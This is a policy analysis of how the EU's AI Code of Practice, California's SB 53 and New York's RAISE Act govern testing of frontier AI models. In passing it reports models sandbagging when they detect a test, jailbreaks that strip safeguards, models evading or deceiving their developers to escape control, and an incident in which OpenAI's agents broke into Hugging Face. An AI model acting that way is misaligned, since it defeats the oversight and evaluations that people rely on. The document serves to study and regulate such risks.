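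The model evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art". The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that providers of these models accept as the best available. A developer therefore can't justify a weak test just by showing that its competitors use it, but it may use a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out the risk. The evaluations must also include open-ended testing, in which testers explore the model without a fixed list of tasks, because a benchmark only measures abilities that its designers thought of.

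An appendix requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts. The first is internal validity, meaning the result is accurate for the test itself. The developer should keep test questions out of the training data, repeat the test under different conditions and use enough tasks. If a model exploits 8 of 20 software flaws, its success rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 64%. If it exploits 80 of 200, the rate is the same but the interval narrows to about 33% to 47%.

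Greater precision can be expensive. At the prices EquiStamp's chief executive gave for serious unpublished flaws, 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million and 200 would cost $10 million to $20 million. A developer would probably use cheaper tasks for most of the set, which would somewhat weaken the second part of rigour, external validity. External validity is how well the test results indicate the model's behaviour outside the test. For example, a small practice network with no defenders is a poor substitute for a hospital's network. The third part, reproducibility, means that someone else could repeat the test and get a consistent result.

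The appendix also sets a standard for elicitation, which means drawing out a model's abilities. Testers must try to avoid underestimating the model, including when it deliberately performs badly because it detects a test (known as sandbagging). They must use at least as much skill and effort as the misusers in the scenarios could. They must also test the model the way the developer expects people to use it. If it will be sold inside a coding product that can run programs, testing it in a plain chat window isn't enough.

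Testing can understate a model's capabilities if it allows too few attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task 5% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, over five attempts and about 92% over 50. A developer that tests the model once per task could therefore report a low score, even though a criminal who tried 50 times would very likely succeed.

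The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared this standard with what eight developers had reported about their models. It recorded practices such as flexible limits on how much text a model could generate in cyber tests, and results over five attempts in some CBRN tests. Such reports can show that a developer made an effort, but a real attacker may make far more than five attempts.

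The developer can make this standard more or less demanding through its choice of misuser. For protection against theft of the model, the Code describes one of the attackers to defend against as about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. It gives no such profile for elicitation. If the only cyber scenario involves five amateur criminals, the testers need to match only those five. The choice of misuser seems to be one of the most important that the Code leaves to signatories, and it is much less visible than the choice of risk tiers.

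If the developer relies on safeguards to make a risk acceptable, it must test the safeguards too. Testers might try to trick the model into answering forbidden questions ("jailbreaking") or fine-tune it to stop refusing them.

The evaluation team needs technical skill and knowledge of the subject. The Code suggests a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, three years of work in the field, or having designed a published and respected evaluation method. The team must also have enough computing power, staff and engineering support to rerun tests and fix bugs that make the model look less capable than it is.

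Testers must also have adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes access to its internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer must protect that version from theft while testers use it.

The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks and evaluation methods. For a release on 1 June, the developer would have to start testing by about 4 May, and would still have no time to deal with a bad result. Independent external evaluators must also test the model unless an exception applies.

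### From test scores to a decision

To turn a score of, say, 40% on a hacking test into an estimate of risk, the developer first has to model the steps between the AI model's answer and the harm, such as finding a target, getting into its network, avoiding detection and demanding a ransom. It then estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.

Here is an invented example. Suppose that 20 gangs a year attempt the hospital attack, that 2% succeed without the model and 5% would succeed with it, and that each successful attack causes €50 million of damage:

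Without the model: 20 × 0.02 × €50 million = €20 million a year

With the model: 20 × 0.05 × €50 million = €50 million a year

The model would add €30 million of expected damage a year. Such a calculation is useful because the AI Office could dispute each number, but the Code doesn't require this calculation. The developer can express its estimate as a probability distribution, a matrix of likelihood and impact, or a single word such as "moderate". Allowing words is reasonable because numbers for loss of control would be mostly guesswork, but a company can also use a vague word to avoid being proved wrong.

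Next, the developer compares its findings with the tiers in its framework. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The four specified risks always need tiers, but for other risks the developer may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

The comparison must include a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. Suppose a developer sets a cyber tier at 50% success on its hacking test, and its framework requires strict filters and vetted users for models at that tier. If the model scores 40%, a margin of 5 percentage points raises that to 45%, which is still below the tier, but a margin of 15 points raises it to 55%, and the extra safeguards become necessary. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure, so the developer chooses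 both the threshold and the margin.

The developer may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges each risk, and the overall risk, to be acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as adding safeguards and delaying or restricting the release, and then repeat the assessment. By signing the Code, a developer accepts a limit on risk that the Act doesn't contain, although the developer sets that limit itself.

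Safeguards can include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, blocking certain outputs and at first giving access only to vetted users. The developer must also protect the model against theft. This requirement does not apply if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

### The Model Report

Before releasing the model, the developer writes a Model Report for the AI Office. The most important part is a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For the example model, one such condition might be a new tool that raises its hacking score above 45%.

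The report contains all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with an explanation of how the testers elicited and scored the model's answers. It also compares the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the fully elicited model. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and more if the AI Office asks.

The samples are one of the Code's better ideas because they help readers interpret test scores. If a report gives a model a low biology score and the samples show it refusing to answer, a reader can tell that the test measured its refusals more than its knowledge. Five samples from thousands of runs may miss this problem, but the AI Office can ask for enough to check.

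The developer must also outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how the next versions may differ. This gives the AI Office some advance warning of new capabilities.

The developer must give the AI Office the report by the day of the release, 1 June in the example, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, around 22 June. It must still send an interim version without delay, explaining why it decided to proceed and describing any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The public could therefore be using the model for up to three weeks before the AI Office sees its test results. The Code also requires public summaries in some cases.

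### After the release

The developer must monitor how people use the model, for example through user feedback, bug bounties and searches of public forums. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification, it must reassess the model and update the report within a reasonable time. Such grounds could include a serious incident or a better test that makes the old results look unreliable. If the cause is a change by the developer itself, such as adding a powerful tool, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must send the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of the report's approval.

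For its most capable models on the market, the developer must also provide an update at least every six months, so the first would be due by 1 December. It can skip an update if the model hasn't changed or if it will release a more capable one in less than a month. The developer must review the framework at least every 12 months to assess whether it is adequate and whether the company has followed it.

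The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code replaces this with specific deadlines. They start when the developer learns, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
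| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably fall into the five-day category. Even if Article 55 doesn't cover models still in testing, OpenAI has signed the Code, and its commitment on incidents covers a model's entire life, including development before release.

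### The lighter path for similar models

Developers often release smaller or cheaper versions of existing models. The Code has fewer requirements for a "similarly safe or safer model", which a developer identifies by comparing it with a "safe reference model".

A reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication can qualify without that assessment. In either case, the developer must have no reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. The developer must also know the model well enough to assess it fully, which includes having the weights, so it normally can't use a competitor's closed model.

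The new model must then meet three conditions. First, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. Second, the model must score no higher on relevant state-of-the-art benchmarks, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk. Third, the developer must know of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would make the new model materially more dangerous. The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model could meet the conditions for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks.

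Suppose the developer in the example distils its model into one with 20 billion parameters. If the smaller model qualifies, the developer doesn't have to use external evaluators or publish summaries for it. If it qualifies for every risk, the developer doesn't have to provide the six-monthly updates either. The developer must still assess the model internally and explain to the AI Office why the model meets the conditions, but can reuse earlier work that remains appropriate.

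The lighter path mostly removes outside checks, based on the developer's own comparison. This is reasonable for a smaller copy of a well-tested model, but harder to defend when the reference model predates July 2025 and never went through the Code's process. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

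### Disputes over the Code

Some critics thought the Code would demand too much. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. A more specific complaint is that the Code covers too broad a range of risks and models, so a company with a fairly harmless model could spend months looking for dangers it has no realistic prospect of causing. Even CSET, which supports the chapter's approach, judged that it goes "far beyond current industry practices".

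The drafters partly agree with the complaint about scope. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute's edition, they said they wrote the chapter for the few providers of the most advanced models, while estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the compute threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures other than compute, and give companies a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption of systemic risk. The chapter also allows smaller companies to give less detail in their Model Reports.

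This is a good answer for a company whose model is well behind the frontier, but it doesn't help a leading developer that considers the process too slow. Such a developer can shorten the delay by testing early versions during training and reusing results that are still valid, but it can't avoid it altogether if the final version behaves differently.

Other critics thought that the Code would demand too little. In March 2025, *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) objected that the draft confused whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class, which depends on its capabilities, with which risks its provider must assess. The letter argued that the provider of such a model must assess all the systemic risks it presents to society, and that the Act's definition did "not need further narrowing on severity or significance".

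The drafters took nearly the opposite position in their statement, asking the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. The Act's wording supports the drafters more, since it defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. But the letter's signatories had reason to fear that a provider could use that phrase to dismiss a serious harm simply because weaker models also cause it. The final chapter still requires developers to consider fundamental rights and democracy, but it does not make harm to them a specified risk.

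Another objection is that companies decide how much risk the public should bear. CSET notes that tolerance for risk may vary among stakeholders, and a company that has spent heavily on a model has an interest in finding its risks acceptable. The drafters said in general terms that they had faced "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". One constraint was presumably Article 55, since a voluntary code that explains how to comply with the article could hardly impose a limit on risk that the article doesn't contain.

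Later versions of the Code could be stricter. The Commission says that the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and the drafters also wanted a procedure for rare emergency updates. But the Commission will invite signatories to sign each new version, which suggests that a company could decline a version it disliked and follow only the Act itself.

For now, the main check on a company's judgement is the AI Office's ability to read a Model Report closely enough to challenge it. The drafters recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people, well above the 40 that Agence Europe reported, and paying technical specialists much more than governments usually do.

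## California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It describes assessment methods in far less detail than the EU's Code of Practice. Large frontier developers must publish and follow their own rules for assessing catastrophic risk, but the law sets hardly any standard for the quality of those rules. Legislators adopted this approach after a more demanding bill, SB 1047, failed in 2024.

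### The testing that SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener was the main author of both SB 53 and SB 1047. SB 1047 mainly covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a developer would have needed a written safety protocol before it started training. The protocol would have had to include a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It would also have had to explain how the tests dealt with possible changes after training, such as fine-tuning the model or removing its safeguards.

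Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, and record the tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. The bill would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year.

SB 1047 didn't name particular tests either, but it required developers to take reasonable care, and a court could have judged whether they had. The bill listed factors for this judgement, including the quality of the developer's protocol, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. A developer that followed a weak protocol might therefore still have failed to take reasonable care.

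If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, California's attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the market cost of the compute used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If the compute cost $100 million, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have asked a court for damages or for an order to stop the violation.

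### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He complained that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said he wanted a law based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

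CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom and said the bill would have stifled innovation. Wiener called the veto a setback for the oversight of massive corporations, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*.

Newsom's point about small models was reasonable, but he then signed SB 53, which also selects models by training compute and adds a revenue test that exempts smaller companies from most of its duties.

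### An expert report and a narrower bill

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group. It published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 and summed up its approach as "trust but verify". Companies would choose how to manage risk, but they would have to disclose more, and others could check their claims.

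According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the experts argued for disclosure by comparing AI companies with the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. They argued that AI developers likewise know more than anyone else about what their models can do, so policymakers need access to that knowledge.

Amendments to Wiener's new bill kept the disclosure requirements but removed much of the verification. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, although the experts had emphasised independent evaluation. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. However, the threshold for the risks covered fell from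 more than 100 deaths, as described in an earlier analysis by the same committee, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in the final law.

The state Senate approved the final version by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

### Which harms count

The Act's definition of catastrophic risk determines what a developer's framework has to cover. Under section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code, in the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the deaths, injuries or property damage must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of these things:

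- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's wording on cyberattacks leaves out much of what people usually mean by cyber risk. If criminals use a model to find software flaws and write attack code but direct the operation themselves, the attack has human oversight. On the most natural reading, it therefore falls outside the definition, however much damage it does. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure, and signatories of the EU Code must also assess this kind of help. Developers can include such help in their Californian frameworks, but SB 53 doesn't require them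 to.

The $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident, so a thousand separate thefts of $2 million each would not meet it, even though they would total $2 billion.

The Act excludes several risks. The most important exclusion for testing covers information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer testing for biological risk can therefore discount information that people could find in textbooks or through a search engine, but not information they could get only from other foundation models.

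The other exclusions are lawful activity by the federal government, harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm, and losses in equity value. If a cyberattack caused $100 million of damage to a company's property and its shares then fell by $5 billion, only the $100 million would count.

### The ten subjects of the framework

Section 22757.12 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

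1. incorporating national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices;
2. defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying safeguards based on the results of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
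5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when it has changed a model enough to owe a new report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes;
10. assessing and managing the risks of its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

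The list covers many of the same topics as the EU Code, but mostly without detailed requirements. SB 53 has no equivalent to the Code's rules on state-of-the-art evaluations, safety margins and elicitation. According to the Assembly committee, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks.

The committee's word "whether" is probably a little too strong. The Act defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, so a document with no way of assessing them would arguably not be a framework. The committee's reading is more plausible for outside evaluators, because a company that writes that it rarely uses them has described its approach.

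### A developer that promises much and one that promises little

The Act makes the developer's own framework binding, rather than prescribing a test, threshold or result. This can have odd consequences.

Company A says in its framework that it will test each model on 200 unpublished hacking tasks, with 50 attempts per task, and that two external evaluators will repeat the tests. If the model solves more than 30% of the tasks, the company will add safeguards before release. With a competitor's launch approaching, Company A makes only 20 attempts per task and hires one evaluator. The model solves 10% of the tasks, and the company releases it.

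Under Company B's framework, staff test each model with a benchmark they consider suitable, senior managers weigh the results, and the company uses outside evaluators when it sees a need. The company runs a public benchmark once, without giving the model any tools, and the model solves 60% of the tasks. The managers decide that the risk is acceptable and release the model without outside testing.

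Company A has broken the law because it didn't follow its framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty. Company B has probably complied, although it knows much less about its model and has more reason to worry about it. A court could have asked whether Company B took reasonable care under SB 1047, but under SB 53 the attorney general would have to argue that its framework had too little content to count as a "compliant document". That would be difficult if the framework at least briefly addressed all ten subjects.

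Company A could also have changed its promise. A developer can weaken its framework without anyone's permission, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. Company A could therefore drop the second evaluator on 1 June, release the model on 2 June and wait until 1 July to publish the new version and justification. The attorney general might argue that the old version remains binding until the company publishes the new one, but the Act doesn't settle this.

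SB 53 makes it risky for a company to break a promise quietly, but it does much less to stop the company from withdrawing one openly. Companies have a legal reason to promise less, but they must publish the weaker promise, so customers, journalists and their own staff can compare it with competitors' promises. Anthropic supported the bill partly because it feared that companies would otherwise scale back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

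### Reports and false statements

When a large frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must summarise in its transparency report the catastrophic risk assessments it conducted under its framework, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. The developer can include these summaries in its system card. SB 1047 would have required records that let someone else repeat the tests, but SB 53 requires only summaries, so Company B could meet this duty with a few honest paragraphs about its benchmark.

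A frontier developer with $500 million or less in revenue doesn't have to report any assessment. It only has to publish basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. Because revenue is measured over the preceding calendar year, this lighter duty would apply to a start-up that had raised billions of dollars and trained one of the world's most capable models but had sold only $300 million of services that year.

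The transparency report is only due when a developer makes a model available to others, but a model can be dangerous before then, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A large developer must therefore also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" it has made of the risks from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer informs the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. The office keeps them confidential.

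The Act also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers must not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. Both rules exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. These rules are probably the most serious constraint on Company B. It can run a poor test, but the attorney general would have grounds to sue if it then advertised its model as "rigorously tested for cyber risk".

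### Penalties

Under section 22757.15, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report a critical safety incident or fails to comply with its framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The section sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers, although they also have duties under the Act.

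For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's $1 million limit is 0.005% of a year's sales, while the EU's limit would be 3%. The difference may be smaller in practice, because the Californian limit applies to each violation and SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations. Company A, which made too few attempts on 200 tasks, may have committed one violation or 200. The section also doesn't mention court orders to stop a release, which the attorney general could have sought under SB 1047.

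### Support and objections

Anthropic wrote to legislators that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and create a level playing field. But requiring leading companies to do what they already do won't improve their testing much. The law matters more for companies that have been doing less, or that might want to do less in future.

CalChamber and two technology industry groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. They thought a $1 million penalty was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also wanted the law to make clear that a developer isn't responsible for a model after an unaffiliated company has substantially modified it.

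Their best argument was about the revenue test. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build an influential and potentially risky model. The governor's experts had used the same example and cautioned against thresholds based on the developer's size. The committee replied that companies with more resources should carry the heavier duties. That makes sense as a way to share the costs, but a model can be just as dangerous when its developer has little revenue.

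Others see the narrow scope as an advantage. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* described the law as flawed but suggested it as a model for other states, which might otherwise each define the frontier differently. A Michigan bill, for example, had no compute threshold and covered any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

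### Implementation in 2026

The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has set up a secure online portal through its California Cybersecurity Integration Center. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, developers use the portal to submit their summaries of internal-use risks, and developers and members of the public can use it to report critical safety incidents. The office's public instructions on the summaries repeat the sentence in the statute and don't specify how long or detailed a summary should be.

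The Department of Technology is reviewing the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must send recommendations to the Legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It accepted public comments for the first review until the end of May 2026, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The department had not filed a report by August, according to *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the State of California's register of agency reports.

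The department can only recommend changes to the definitions, which the Legislature must then pass as a new law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that earlier drafts would have let the attorney general change the definitions by regulation. The Assembly committee noted that the department could recommend criteria based on what models can do. However, the Act also tells the department to consider how early and how easily a company can work out whether the law covers it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer, which favours criteria based on compute and revenue.

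One question for the review is how to count compute when a company fine-tunes another company's model. The Act counts the original training run plus any later modifications that "the developer" applies, but it does not specify whether the original run counts if another company carried it out. For example, if an open-weight model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train and a second company fine-tunes it with another 10^24, the second company becomes a frontier developer if it must count both, for a total of 1.11 × 10^26, but is at 1% of the threshold if it counts only its own work.

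Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that both readings cause problems. Under the first, Airbnb might qualify as a frontier developer if it fine-tuned Qwen, a Chinese model, for customer service. Under the second, companies that build products on fine-tuned open models could offer near-frontier capabilities with little oversight. Lawfare suggests counting all the compute but narrowing the definition of a frontier developer. This seems sensible because which models the law covers is a separate question from which companies it regulates.

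The most extensive advice on implementation so far is *Trust but Verify*, which Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others wrote for the Carnegie Endowment and published on 10 November 2026. Some of them have connections to the law. Cuéllar, who helped lead the governor's expert group, has since joined Anthropic, and Michael Chen now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues recommend that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. The choices they list as still open include which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort through incident reports.

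SB 53 gives no state agency the right to test a model and no longer requires an audit, so those who describe it as empowering government bodies to verify what companies claim are being generous. The state can compare a company's documents with one another and with what employees report, but it has no test results of its own to compare them with.

The level of detail in frameworks matters most for testing, but state agencies have the least power over it. The Act lets the Office of Emergency Services adopt regulations that recognise equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, but it doesn't authorise the office to set standards for frameworks. The Department of Technology's review covers only the three definitions. To require more detail, the Legislature would have to amend the Act, or the attorney general would have to sue a company and persuade a judge that its vague framework doesn't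 comply.

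## New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of it closely follows California's SB 53, but it also lets a state office write rules. The legislature passed a much stricter version in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). According to the law firm Davis Polk, she signed on the condition that the legislature pass amendments she and the legislature had already agreed on. She signed those amendments on 27 March 2026.

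### The bill that passed in June 2025

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have required large developers to implement a written safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model. The protocol had to describe in detail how the developer would test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties or at least $1 billion of damage, caused either by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model that committed a serious crime without meaningful human intervention.

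The bill required the testing procedure to examine whether people could increase the risk by misusing the model, modifying it, running it with more computing power, combining it with other software or using it to create another frontier model. The procedure also had to examine whether the model could evade the control of its developer or user. Company B, the invented developer in the previous section, ran one benchmark without giving its model any tools. That test would not have covered most of these requirements.

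The bill would also have required the developer to record its tests and results, when reasonably possible, in enough detail for third parties to repeat the tests. The developer would have had to keep these records for as long as it deployed the model, plus five years. The bill didn't require an outside audit, but the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could have asked for the protocol with only the redactions that federal law requires.

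Finally, the bill prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Deploying included the developer's own use of the model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation.

The amended law is very different:

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations |
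| Developers with the full duties | Over $100 million spent in total on compute to train frontier models | Over $500 million in revenue, with affiliates, in the preceding calendar year |
| Casualties that count | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Test records | Enough detail for others to repeat the tests | Published summaries |
| Model that poses an unreasonable risk | Developer may not deploy it | No ban |
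| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Court orders | Attorney general can seek them | No provision |

The June bill's rule on distilled models addressed one of the main weaknesses of compute thresholds. At the optimistic price of $7 million for 10^25 operations, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, so the bill could have covered a distilled model at about 7% of the usual compute threshold. The bill's spending test would also have covered a start-up with little revenue that had trained a leading model. Under the amended law, that start-up has only the basic duties.

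### Why the testing duties disappeared

The changes followed pressure from the technology industry, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. One complaint was that the bill would hurt start-ups. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a close reading of the bill, replied that "exactly zero" of the 9,000 start-ups in question would have had to do anything. This was probably right, since very few start-ups spend $100 million on training compute.

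According to *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, universities also joined the campaign against the bill. The paper noted that some members of the AI Alliance, which includes many academic institutions, had partnerships with AI companies. The bill exempted academic research at accredited universities, so it posed little threat to their own work. They may have had more reason to worry that companies would release fewer models for them to study.

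Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* made a better objection. It argued that the ban gave the attorney general extraordinary discretion to decide what counted as an "unreasonable risk". The attorney general would still have had to persuade a judge, but the bill gave the judge little guidance on which risks were unreasonable. California's failed SB 1047 had at least listed factors for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Under the New York bill, a developer whose model gave a novice modest help with making a pathogen might have learned only in court whether it could release the model.

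Hochul's stated aim was to match California. She said the law would create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" (quoted in Government Technology). In her signing statement, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she said she was signing based on an agreement that included a new office to receive reports.

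"Defanged" is a fair description of the changes to the bill, at least for assessment. The ban's vagueness and the wish to match California are decent reasons for removing the ban, but they don't explain the removal of the duty to keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated. That duty was among the most specific in the bill, and a developer could have complied with it without breaking any California rule.

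The June bill was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. She signed the amendments on 27 March, so New York seems to have had a ban on unreasonably dangerous models, at least on paper, for about a week.

### Where the law differs from California's

The amended law is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). As in California, large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework, and summarise their assessments when they release a model.

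California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. This difference could matter for testing. Company B's vague framework might satisfy California's requirement, but New York's attorney general would have a stronger argument that it isn't a "compliant document".

New York also has a regulator, an office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS) that implements the Act and can adopt rules. In both states, the summaries of risks from internal use are due every three months by default. A developer in California can adopt another reasonable schedule by informing the state, but in New York the office has to agree to it.

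**Disclosure statements and fees.** A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the cost of administering the Act. The statement identifies the developer, its offices, its contacts and its main owners. The developer must renew it at least every two years. The Act doesn't specify whether developers pay equal shares or larger ones pay more.

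If a developer doesn't file the statement, the office can, after a hearing, impose a penalty of $1,000 a day, which adds up to $365,000 over a full year. A large AI company could easily afford that. The attorney general might also be able to seek the larger penalties, because the statement is arguably a document that the Act requires the company to transmit.

Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has.

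The shorter deadline applies to fewer kinds of incidents than the June bill covered. That bill included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It might well have covered the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Under the amended law, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model normally counts only if it causes death or injury. Without casualties or catastrophic damage, developers have to report an incident only if their model deceived them to get around their controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, and thereby showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

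**Penalties.** The first violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, as in California, but each later one can cost up to $3 million. Like California's law, New York's Act doesn't settle how to count violations. Company A, the invented developer that made too few attempts on 200 hacking tasks, would face a maximum of $1 million if a court counted one violation and $598 million if it counted 200. In California, the maximum for 200 violations would be $200 million.

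The Act covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, even if the companies are based elsewhere. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities, and it also exempts Empire AI, a computing consortium with public and private funding. Few universities could afford to train a frontier model, so the exemption for Empire AI may matter more.

### DIGIT and the first deadlines

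The new DFS office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). On 21 September 2026 Hochul appointed Marc Gilman as deputy director for the RAISE Act. He was DIGIT's first full-time hire, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, although DFS staff with experience in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law.

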